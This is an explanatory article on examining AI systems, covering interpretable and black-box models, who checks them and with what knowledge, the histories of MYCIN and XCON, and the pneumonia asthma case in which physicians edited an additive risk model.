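# Interpretable and Black-Box AI Systems: Who Can Examine Them and What They Need to Know

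## Why AI systems are hard to examine and who has to examine them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that does work people usually associate with judgement, such as estimating a risk, ranking applications or answering a question. Hospitals, banks, police forces and welfare offices use these programs, and they make mistakes. To find a mistake, a person needs access to the system and enough knowledge to recognise a fault, but people who have one often lack the other. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, when they built the first programs that could print reasons for their medical advice. The field is now called explainable AI, or XAI.

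### One patient, three systems

Suppose a clinic wants to decide which patients to examine for cervical cancer. One patient smokes and has had one sexually transmitted disease (STD). She has never been pregnant and does not use hormonal contraceptives or an intrauterine device. Three quite different programs could assess her.

The first program consists of rules that a gynaecologist dictated and a programmer typed in. One rule recommends an examination if the patient smokes and has had any STD. Anyone can see why the program picked her out and can argue with the rule, for example by asking why smoking should count only in combination with an STD. But the rule comes with no evidence, so it is only as reliable as the gynaecologist's judgment.

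The second program adds up points for the patient's risk factors, each with a weight that a computer estimated from the records of earlier patients. It then converts the total into a probability, which is 14% for this patient. A reader can look up every weight and see that the STD added about three times as much to her total as smoking did.

The third is a neural network, a program that passes the inputs through layers of simple arithmetic governed by thousands of weights. Suppose it also gives 14%. A reader who opens the file can see every weight and could, with patience, repeat the calculation by hand. But no single weight represents the effect of smoking. To find out what smoking contributed, the reader has to change the smoking entry from yes to no and run the program again, and the answer may not hold for the next patient.

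The first program is a knowledge-based system, or expert system, which reasons from facts and rules that people wrote down. The second is an interpretable model, a learned model whose form lets a person follow how inputs lead to an output. Specifically, it is an additive model, which adds one curve per input, and here every curve is a straight line. The neural network is a black-box model, which a given person cannot follow because it is too complex or because somebody keeps its workings secret. Whether a model is a black box therefore depends on the person, and the second program is also one to the clinic if the supplier refuses to disclose the weights.

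People who have to work with a black box often use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Such an explanation might list the inputs that mattered most for a particular patient. These explanations approximate the model and can be wrong about it. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, that they can mislead people about a model and give them unwarranted confidence in it. The researchers advise developers to prefer interpretable models wherever performance allows.

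### Logistic regression and AUC

The points program is a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. Its weights come from a worked example by Christoph Molnar, who writes on interpretable machine learning. The sum starts at −2.91. Smoking adds 0.26 and each diagnosed STD adds 0.82, so this patient's total is −2.91 + 0.26 + 0.82 = −1.83. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1, here 0.138 (13.8%). Without the STD, the total would be −2.65 and the probability 6.6%.

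The weights affect the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In an example from UCLA, the probability of success is 0.8 and the probability of failure is 0.2, so the odds of success are 4 to 1. In Molnar's model, each additional STD multiplies any patient's odds of cancer by 2.27.

Examining his table takes more than one kind of reader, even though the model has only five inputs. Hormonal contraceptives have a weight of −0.12, which lowers the estimated risk. A gynaecologist might object, since epidemiologists have linked long use of the pill to a higher risk of cervical cancer. A statistician would reply that, with a standard error of 0.30, the data are too imprecise to show whether the effect is positive or negative. The same is true of smoking, which has a weight of 0.26 and a standard error of 0.37.

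People often compare models by their AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if a model gives two patients with cancer scores of 0.30 and 0.14, and three patients without it scores of 0.20, 0.07 and 0.05, there are six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher score in every pair except 0.14 against 0.20, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. In Google's example, a spam filter with an AUC of 1 gives every spam email a higher probability of being spam than any legitimate email.

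Halving every score in the example would change every probability but leave the AUC at 0.83. The AUC also does not depend on the threshold above which the clinic acts, so a manager who knows only that it is 0.83 cannot tell how many healthy women the clinic would call in.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave the standard account of why outsiders cannot follow such systems, distinguishing three sources of opacity.

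AI systems can be hard to examine for three reasons. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a company hides its model from competitors or an agency hides it from people who might game it. The second is a lack of technical skill, because reading code and statistical output is a specialist skill that most people who encounter these systems have not learnt. The third is a mismatch between how a machine computes and how people reason. Burrell's example was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two stacked loops, but the network does not divide the task that way, and its weights do not correspond to anything a person would name.

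Each problem needs different remedies. The owner can end secrecy by publishing the model, a court can order disclosure, or an auditor can examine the model in confidence. Organisations can make up for a lack of skill by training people or hiring someone who can interpret the model for them. These measures do little about the mismatch, which calls for a simpler model, systematic experiments on the complex one, or a decision not to use it for the task. An agency that publishes a neural network's weights ends the secrecy but does not make the network easier for the public to understand. A course in statistics does not help a caseworker whose supplier treats the model as a trade secret.

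Burrell wrote about machine learning, but a system of hand-written rules can also be too large for a person to understand. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that thousands of intersecting rules can be more than a person can hold in mind, and so can a regression with thousands of variables.

### How current research sorts AI systems

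Rystrøm and colleagues identify five types of AI system. They treat two systems as different types only if the difference changes what people can do with them, for instance whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic.

| Type | What sets it apart | Example | What an examiner can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People wrote the rules in code | Benefit eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California | The rules, and their effect on real cases |
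| Glass-box | The rules come from data, and experts can inspect them | The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a logistic regression that scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 | Weights and inputs |
| Black-box | Trained for one task; even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the logic | Amazon's abandoned résumé screener, which marked down mentions of women's colleges | Behaviour on test cases |
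| General-purpose | Trained broadly, usually by an outside provider, then adapted | New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly advised that employers could take a cut of workers' tips | Behaviour on the local task, and the provider's own practices |
| Agentic | Pursues goals over many steps and acts on its surroundings | Estonia's planned upgrade of its Bürokratt chatbot | The process while it runs |

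"Glass-box" here means interpretable. "Hand-coded" includes both knowledge-based systems and benefit calculators too simple to be called expert systems. "Black-box" refers only to complexity, so a logistic regression that a vendor keeps secret still counts as glass-box, even though nobody outside the firm can examine it. Secrecy, Burrell's first source of opacity, therefore has to be checked separately for every type of system.

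Specialists disagree about whether making a model more interpretable must make it less flexible. Rystrøm and colleagues call this trade-off a technical inevitability. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research suggesting that the two need not conflict when you consider the whole process of building a model, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made a similar argument about high-stakes decisions.

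Rystrøm and colleagues also used the typology to assess 91 frequently cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. They could not tell which type of system 55% of the papers had studied, and 41% drew conclusions broader than their evidence. None studied an agentic system. The percentages are rough because the team did not measure how often two independent readers agreed. They are also conservative, because a second reader could remove the first reader's criticisms but not add any. Still, a claim that "AI" is opaque, biased or accountable means little unless readers know which type of system it concerns, such as a benefits rule or a chatbot.

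### Who examines a system, and what they ask

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes developers, users, affected parties, regulators and deployers (those who put a system into service). One person can belong to several classes. Developers examine their own work as they build it. Among everyone else, it helps to separate the managers who decide on a system from the domain experts who know the field it is used in.

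Managers have to decide whether the organisation should rely on the system at all. They need to know how it performs on their own cases, what consequences its errors have and who is responsible for them. Ramachandram and colleagues suggest sorting applications by risk, since low-stakes ones may need no explanation. With general-purpose models, Rystrøm and colleagues think it can be tempting to accept the provider's benchmark results instead of testing the model locally, and they cite the MyCity chatbot as an example of the consequences.

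A domain expert, such as a physician or a caseworker, asks whether a pattern in the model is sound. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) regard trusted experts as a uniquely important check, but computers now produce output far faster than experts can review it. They propose that experts focus on cases near the decision boundary and on high-risk groups, and that reviews be blind. In one study of an inherited heart disease, biologists judged gene interactions without knowing which ones an algorithm had picked out and which were middling or random.

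The reason for such precautions is that a medical expert may approve a false explanation of a faulty model because the explanation is medically sound. Ramachandram and colleagues report a 2023 finding that domain experts trusted an explanation when it agreed with what they already believed, while laypeople trusted it when it represented the model faithfully.

The user has a narrower question, which is whether to follow the system's output in the case at hand. Typical users are doctors, loan officers, judges and hiring managers. Many are also domain experts, but they rarely know how the system works. According to Langer and colleagues, a user who trusts the system too little keeps intervening and loses its benefit, while one who trusts it too much stops questioning it. Users also have little time to decide. A radiologist reading a stroke patient's scan, for example, cannot wait for a full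 explanation.

Affected people, those the system scores or makes decisions about, want to know whether it is right about them. They know things about themselves that are hard to learn from anyone else. If a clinic's file on a patient lists an STD that belongs to another woman with the same name, the patient may be the only person who can point out the mistake, and she can do so only if somebody shows her the file. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) notes that European data protection law provides a right to contest automated decisions, and that lawyers, judges and activists may also want to pursue such challenges.

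Regulators ask whether the system complies with the law. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) explains that Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act is about giving deployers the information to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Few regulations define how much explanation is enough, according to Ramachandram and colleagues. The formality that regulators and auditors need may also conflict with the simplicity that users want (*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025), so one document is unlikely to serve both.

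Researchers have listed these needs more thoroughly than they have tested how to meet them. Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that recommend explainability for a particular purpose, and most of them gave no empirical evidence that it achieves that purpose.

### Four kinds of knowledge

A person's job title is a poor guide to what they can spot in an AI system. Suresh and colleagues raise this objection to earlier schemes, in which a model's "consumer" could be a doctor or a patient. They instead ask what someone knows about machine learning, the field the data come from, and the setting where people use the system. They count lived experience as knowledge on a par with textbook theory. Their three contexts correspond roughly to technical, domain and local knowledge. Legal knowledge should be a separate category, because people who know medicine or welfare work well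 often do not know the statute that governs the software.

In an example from Rystrøm and colleagues, a hand-coded rule refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. A programmer with technical knowledge can confirm that the code does this. Someone with domain knowledge of benefits policy can say whether six months is a sensible limit. It may take someone with local knowledge, such as a clerk who handles the files, to notice that the office records maternity leave as unemployment. A lawyer would then have to judge whether the resulting refusals unlawfully discriminate against women. Although the rule is a single readable line, the programmer and the policy expert could both approve it without noticing the fault.

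These people also have to understand one another. Sanchez and Yu observe that "bias" means a systematic deviation of an estimate to a statistician but suggests unfair treatment to a regulator. Organisations therefore depend on knowledge brokers, who translate between the people who build a system and those who act on its output. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) gives this role to data analysts. When a domain expert asks whether to believe a result, the analyst turns that into questions that can be tested on the model, such as whether it has overfitted (learned chance patterns in its training data).

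### Concentrated expertise

Sometimes only a few people can explain, change or check a system that an organisation depends on. This concentrated expertise carries several risks.

The most obvious problem is dependence on the few people who understand the system. If two analysts maintain a risk model and both leave, their successors can run it but may be afraid to change it. An organisation can also lose this knowledge to a supplier. Rystrøm and colleagues describe how general-purpose models let an agency adopt AI without specialist engineers, while training, data and design remain with the provider. The agency then has little control over the system.

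A wrong assumption may also go uncorrected for years, even if no one hides it, because colleagues who cannot read the model cannot challenge the person who can.

The third risk is a shift of influence. Whoever translates a score into advice chooses which reservations to pass on, and a manager who cannot read the model hears only those. Influence also shifts when officials' discretion moves into software. Rystrøm and colleagues note that rule-based benefit systems encoded judgements that individual officials used to make case by case. The people who write and interpret the code gain a say in policy that perhaps nobody meant to give them.

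European law will soon require some protection against this. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk AI systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the first group of systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. An organisation with one competent person could perhaps satisfy the wording but would still have nobody to check that person's work.

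An interpretable system can leave an organisation just as dependent on a few experts as a black box can. This can happen when one engineer has extended a set of if-then rules for ten years, even though every rule is in plain words.

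## Expert systems and the people who maintained their rules

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, spent most of the 1980s extending the large set of if-then rules in R1, later called XCON, a program that worked out how to assemble the computers customers had ordered. Maintaining it took a dozen people. A group at Stanford University developed an older expert system, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise on the treatment of severe bacterial infections, and intended physicians to question it.

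### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN's builders kept its medical knowledge in several hundred rules, separate from the code that applied them. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of their 1984 book on the project, reproduces an example from 1974. Under Rule 200, there is strong evidence that an organism grown from a patient's blood is a *Bacteroides* if it is rod-shaped, does not hold the violet dye of the Gram stain, grows without oxygen and entered the body through the gut. The person who entered the rule typed it in near-English and rated its certainty at 9 out of 10. MYCIN translated the text into internal code, then translated the code back into English and printed the result for approval. The typist could see, for instance, that the program had split "gram negative rod" into two conditions, one for the stain and one for the shape.

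MYCIN reasoned backward from the question it had to settle, a procedure called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collected every rule whose conclusion named one and tested each rule's conditions. One condition of Rule 200, for example, concerned where the organism had entered the body. If another rule could conclude that, the program tested that rule's conditions in turn. If no rule could supply the fact, it prompted the physician for it. MYCIN kept testing rules after one succeeded, because several rules might each add some evidence about the same organism.

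MYCIN combined evidence by giving each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is x + y(1 − x). Suppose one rule supports *Bacteroides* with 0.6 and another with 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 to full certainty, and the second closes half of that gap, so the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The total is the same in either order. The program also multiplies each rule's own factor by that of its least certain condition, so a doubtful condition weakens the rule. If the physician's certainty about the gut is 0.5, Rule 200 contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

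Experts chose these factors themselves, whereas the weights in a logistic regression are estimated from data. A factor of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such patients have the organism. The experts found the numbers hard to choose, and some wanted to look at similar rules first so that they could place the new evidence between stronger and weaker items. The formula can also count the same evidence twice. If two rules rely on one stain result and the laboratory got the stain wrong, the error enters the total twice, although a physician who read either rule would see nothing wrong with it.

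### Asking MYCIN why

During a MYCIN consultation, the physician could respond to a question by typing WHY. If the question was how the organism had entered the body, the program would print Rule 200, list the conditions it had already established and show that the route of entry was still undetermined. Typing WHY again showed why the program needed to identify the organism, which was to choose a drug. HOW traced the reasoning in the other direction. It listed the rules behind a conclusion, and the physician could use HOW again on any condition in those rules.

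These answers came from the same rules that produced the advice, so they could not misdescribe the calculation in the way a post-hoc explanation of a neural network can. The builders wanted the answers to help experts follow a faulty line of reasoning well enough to correct the rules.

In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN's advice on ten cases of meningitis. They collected prescriptions for each case from MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and added the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from outside Stanford then judged every prescription without knowing where it came from, so each prescriber received 80 ratings. The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the faculty specialists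 and 30% for the student.

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two verdicts out of 80, on ten cases, so the result is stronger evidence that it was about as good as a specialist than that it was the best. Outside experts rejected more than a third of what even the highest-rated physician prescribed, so the standard for checking MYCIN was itself in dispute. Yu and colleagues did not test whether WHY and HOW helped a physician catch a bad rule, and MYCIN never went into routine hospital use, so there is no record from practice either.

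### What the rules left out

The main criticism of MYCIN's explanations came from inside the Stanford group. William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON, and found that the rules were not enough. He explained why in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983).

One of his examples was a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and teeth and can discolour them permanently, but the rule did not include this reason. Without it, a student could only memorise the rule, and someone revising it could not tell from the text whether it should still apply to a child with a life-threatening infection and no other drug available.

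The order of the conditions also reflected knowledge that nobody had written down. A rule about bacterial meningitis required the patient to be over 17 and then to be an alcoholic. The age condition has little to do with bacteria. Whoever wrote the rule put it first so that the program would not ask whether a small child drank. Clancey found that broader strategy, such as which possibilities a physician should consider first, was also implicit in the order of conditions and rules. A physician could read every rule and agree with each without seeing the plan of the diagnosis. WHY could not explain that plan, because it could print only what the rules contained.

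*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases through short chains of rules, with no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. Some programs did reason from underlying principles. Sophie, for example, diagnosed faults in physical devices by working out how they ought to behave. But such programs were usually too slow for large practical problems, and in 1986 people used them only for research. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) looked back on the programs he had built in response to the problem. One of them, NEOMYCIN, kept its diagnostic strategy in rules separate from the medical facts, so that a reader could examine the strategy.

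MYCIN's builders had expected each rule to be independent enough for a physician to add one without looking at the rest or learning how the program chained rules and combined certainty factors. They had to give up this assumption because an expert sometimes needed to know how a rule would be used and how it would affect the final answer. Medical knowledge was therefore not always enough to check a rule, even one in plain English.

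The group relied on knowledge engineers, an early kind of knowledge broker, who interviewed the experts and typed in the rules. The physician said what to change, and the engineer changed it and reran old cases. If those still came out right, the physician tried new cases until one came out wrong, and the two began again. The engineers knew far less medicine than the physicians, and the builders accepted that some misunderstanding was unavoidable. The builders also wrote a program, TEIRESIAS, to let experts do more of this work alone. They considered the experiment highly successful, but the infectious disease specialists never routinely used all of it.

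### XCON's first orders

Mistakes in the program's reasoning were easier to notice at Digital than in medicine, because somebody soon had to build the computer it had configured. The company let customers choose components, and most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 parts. Employees called technical editors checked that the parts would work together and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled them. Digital had tried several times to automate this work with conventional software and failed. In December 1978 it asked researchers at Carnegie Mellon University for help, including McDermott, whose *The Formative Years* (1981) is the fullest account of what followed.

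One of McDermott's rules deals with a module that connects terminals to the computer. The rule applies when the program is placing modules in backplanes (boards with slots), has picked a module of this type and has found a suitable backplane with enough free slots. The program then starts checking for panel space. Applying a rule like this is one small step, and configuring an order typically took about 1,000 of them.

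Unlike MYCIN, which worked backward from a question, XCON worked forward from the order. It compared all its rules with the current state of the configuration, applied one that fitted, and repeated the process. If several rules fitted, it preferred one that covered all the same facts as another plus some more, on the assumption that somebody had written it for a special case. An engineer who added a rule could therefore stop an older, more general one from applying without editing it. To predict what a rule would do, a reader had to know which other rules might take precedence.

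The prototype had about 250 rules and took about three person-months to write. McDermott showed it at Digital in April 1979 and guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. He then gave it more orders, showed the results to configuration experts and wrote new rules whenever they found a fault. By the end of September it had about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that the special cases had required twice as many rules as the basic task.

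In October and November, Digital had six experts check the program's work on the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the other 48. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten concerned details that human configurers did not normally work out. The experts were impressed and recommended regular use. But the team corrected the faults after every ten orders and ran the failed orders again with the next batch, so the test did not measure a fixed program. McDermott later pointed out that 50 orders were also a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

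After the test, many people at Digital expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly. From May to December 1980, however, the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports were split fairly evenly among five causes: errors in the component database, wrong rules, missing rules, faulty input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting the problem. On those figures, wrong or missing rules affected roughly 16% of all orders.

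One fault was of a kind the six experts were unlikely to find. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that XCON added any component that was missing from an order. McDermott was surprised, since adding missing components was one of the main reasons for building the program. But about a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and the plant did not fill the gaps. It assembled what it could while it asked the customer what to do about the rest, so a diagram that included the missing parts was useless to the technicians. The rules correctly described a working computer, but it took someone with local knowledge of the plant to notice that they did not fit how people there worked.

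### The people who maintained XCON

At first, only a few people maintained XCON. In early 1980 a former technical editor checked the program's diagrams at the plant, an engineer named Vaidis Mongirdas corrected the component data, and McDermott fixed the rules on monthly visits. Digital then set up a group of 12, with a manager, three people who collected data, five who maintained and extended the program, and three who worked on how the plants used it. Some of the five maintainers had almost no programming experience. They needed about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, the language of the rules. Every problem report still went to Mongirdas, who decided whether the configuration was wrong and what had caused the error.

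Digital's maintenance group needed longer to take over XCON than to learn the language it was written in. Polit, who worked at Digital, writes in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that the group needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could maintain the system. The maintainers then had no time for XSEL, a related program that helped sales staff put orders together, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, about a year in total. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

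By 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, XCON configured more than 97% of orders for VAX-11 computers and had made configurations faster and more accurate. Digital had by then invested over 50 person-years in the system, and they call the cost of maintenance high but "very worthwhile". They report that of some 2,500 rules the team had added to the original system, about half refined what the program already did, while the rest let it handle new types of computer or new tasks, such as laying out cables. Much of the work therefore came from changes in Digital's products and in what it wanted XCON to do, and better rules at the start would not have avoided it.

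Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
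| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The dates from 1984 onward are publication dates, and some of the counts may be older, which could explain part of the jump at the end. McDermott and Polit both had an interest in presenting XCON as a success, so what they concede about its maintenance is probably reliable.

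The one drop in the table came in 1980, when McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting the program. The rules had become hard to read. Some were redundant, some clusters could be replaced by a single general rule, and some rules did easy things the hard way. Two subtasks had been written in ordinary code because the experts insisted, wrongly, that they had nothing more to add about them. McDermott concluded that a system of this kind has to grow piece by piece, because experts recall what they know only when they see the program make a mistake. This growth also makes the rules convoluted, and he expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

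*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and attributes much of the difficulty in large rule-based systems to rules whose purpose nobody had specified. Clancey had found much the same omission in MYCIN. It frustrated students at Stanford and caused difficulties for engineers at Digital, who had to change rules without knowing what else relied on them.

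### The case for explicit knowledge today

Some researchers concluded that expert systems had failed because they contained too little knowledge. Douglas Lenat thought that programs like MYCIN broke down outside their specialty because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he began building Cyc, a knowledge-based system that records common sense as statements such as "a person cannot be in two places at once."

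Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct, by a process that people cannot interpret. A program that reasons from explicit statements can display each step of even a long argument, and an auditor can look up where each statement came from. They acknowledge that a logic rich enough to express whatever people can say in English makes reasoning much too slow, but say that Cyc's developers found ways around this. They expect trustworthy AI to combine language models with explicit knowledge.

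Recording the source of each statement would have addressed part of Clancey's complaint, since a maintainer could have looked up where the tetracycline rule came from. But the maintainer could not have learned from that record why one condition came before another. A complete list of steps may also be too long for anyone to check.

The usual objection is that writing down the knowledge takes too much labor and money. In *Cyc* (2025), a critical history of the project, Yuxi Liu estimates that it took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce some 30 million statements, and concludes that the system never reached the general intelligence its founder, Lenat, had hoped for. Lenat's supporters can answer that common sense has to be written down only once and can then be used in every application. XCON is weak evidence against this, because half of its rules changed every year, while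 facts about people and places change much more slowly. The argument for explicit knowledge is therefore strongest where the rules are stable or where, as in law and benefits, somebody has to write them down anyway. A computer can also learn short rules from past records, which removes most of the writing, but people still have to check all the rules.

### Rules written by language models

Neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic, now offer a way to reduce the work of writing rules. Amazon brought one to market in August 2025, called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a policy document, such as its rules on leave, and a language model turns the text into variables and logical rules. When a chatbot later answers an employee's question, a separate logic program tests whether the answer agrees with those rules. Amazon advertises up to 99% accuracy for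 this kind of verification. But the logic program checks answers only against the rules it has, so if the language model misread the policy, answers that repeat the misreading will pass.

Models have quickly become better at the translation. Manuj Kant and colleagues, in *Equitable Access to Justice* (2024), asked two OpenAI models to turn a simple health insurance contract into a logic program. GPT-4o failed, but o1-preview, released a few months later, succeeded. Models have become much better at programming since then, so typing and debugging rules would take much less time today than it took Digital's staff.

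The effort needed for checking has fallen less. In *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), Ariel Kennan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Beeck Center tested language models on American food and medical benefit rules. The models did better when the team supplied the policy text and detailed instructions, and when the policy was simple. The team concluded that people must still review the output, because a mistake can cause a family to lose its benefits. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the agency will still need someone who can recognise those that remain.

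Software can do some of the review. In the early 1980s, the Stanford group had a tool that compared each new rule with the existing ones. It flagged rules that gave conflicting conclusions under the same conditions, and rules made redundant by a more general one. A language model can also write test cases and explain a rule in plain words, though its explanation may repeat the misunderstanding behind the rule. None of these checks shows that a consistent set of rules is correct.

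An organisation still needs domain experts and people who know the place where the system runs to check it. If a model had written XCON's rules in an afternoon, the six experts would still have spent about 58 hours on the 50 test orders. The model would also have added the missing components to incomplete orders, because Digital had asked for that, and the plant manager would have made the same complaint.

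## Pneumonia risk models that physicians could read

A model that learns from past records can pick up patterns that no physician would have written as rules. In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers and physicians found one while training models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is also safer for low-risk patients than a hospital stay.

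### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes eight models built from the records of 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. The models used information collected when a patient first arrived, such as age, pulse, blood tests and a chest X-ray.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the size of their lead depended on the data set. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that on one data set the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the other data set, which they later used again, the gap was only about 0.02.

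Another program learned if-then rules from the same kind of records. It was less accurate than the neural network, but anyone could read its rules, and one of them assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma. Rich Caruana, who worked on the network, recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the researchers took this rule to the project's doctors, who regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

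A hospital that used a pneumonia risk model to decide which patients to send home could deny intensive care to patients with asthma. The model would give them low risk scores because earlier patients with asthma had received that care.

The network had learned from the same records, so the team assumed it had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they were more worried that they could not tell what else needed repair. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, the network could have learned to recommend sending pregnant women home. The team set the network aside and used logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

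### One curve per input

Logistic regression is easy to read partly because each input has a linear effect on the score. Every extra year of age adds the same amount, whether the patient is 30 or 80. To get around this limit, the 1990s team had medical experts divide age into ten bands, from 18–39 to 89 and over, so that each band could have its own weight.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients, and let the computer find the shapes itself. Their additive model has the form

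g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the patient's probability of death, and g converts it to log-odds. The constant b sets the baseline. Each fᵢ is a curve for one input, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, and the researchers display it as a coloured map.

The program builds the curves by boosting, or adding up many small corrections. It begins with flat curves. A very small decision tree then splits the patients on one input, say at age 67. If the older group died more often than the model currently predicts, the program raises the age curve slightly for ages above 67 and lowers it slightly for ages below. It does the same for the other inputs in turn, then repeats the cycle many times, each time correcting the errors that remain. Because each tree uses only one input, all the trees for age add up to a single age curve.

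The program then searches for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the finished model has 56 terms for 46 inputs. The researchers repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients. The graph has wide error bars where the resulting curves disagree.

Microsoft, Caruana's employer, later released a version of the method, called the explainable boosting machine, as free software. Amsterdam's welfare office tested one for detecting fraud.

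To read a curve, a physician looks up the patient's value and sees how far the curve is above or below zero. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If a patient's other terms give the average risk of about 10%, the predicted risk is 7.8% at age 40 and 13.6% at age 86.

### Editing the asthma term

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the asthma term is −0.3 and a patient's other terms put her risk at 10%. Her log-odds without asthma are ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197. Adding the asthma term lowers them to −2.497, which gives a risk of 1/(1 + e^2.497) = 0.076, or 7.6%. If the hospital admits only patients with a risk above 8%, it would send her home because of the asthma term.

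A physician who objects to the term can delete it, which returns the patient's predicted risk to 10%, or change it to +0.3, which raises the risk to 13.0%. Neither edit changes the other terms. The program also shifts each curve to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not change their average score.

But physicians cannot get the right value for the new term from the records. Choosing +0.3 would be a personal judgement, much like the certainty factors that experts chose for MYCIN. The edited model would also do worse in a test on past patients, because patients with asthma in those records died less often.

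Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem, because the model can pick up the same pattern from related inputs. Wheezing, for instance, was also in the pneumonia data, and a physician might not recognise the asthma effect there. He advises leaving variables like asthma in, so that people can see the pattern, and editing the model afterwards.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tried using editing to correct a different fault. They trained an explainable boosting machine on a US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. With the same threshold for everyone, the model identified 89.0% of the men who had had one but only 75.4% of the women.

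Over five runs the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other inputs that differ between women and men accounted for the rest. When the researchers also adjusted the baseline for each sex, the gap fell to 1.0 point. Using separate thresholds for women and men instead reduced it to 1.3 points, and that method also works on a black box. Both fixes widened the gap between the sexes in how often a positive result was correct, from 3.8 to 7.0 points. Editing was therefore no more effective than separate thresholds, but it leaves a list of changes to named terms that somebody else can check and undo.

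### Other patterns in the pneumonia data

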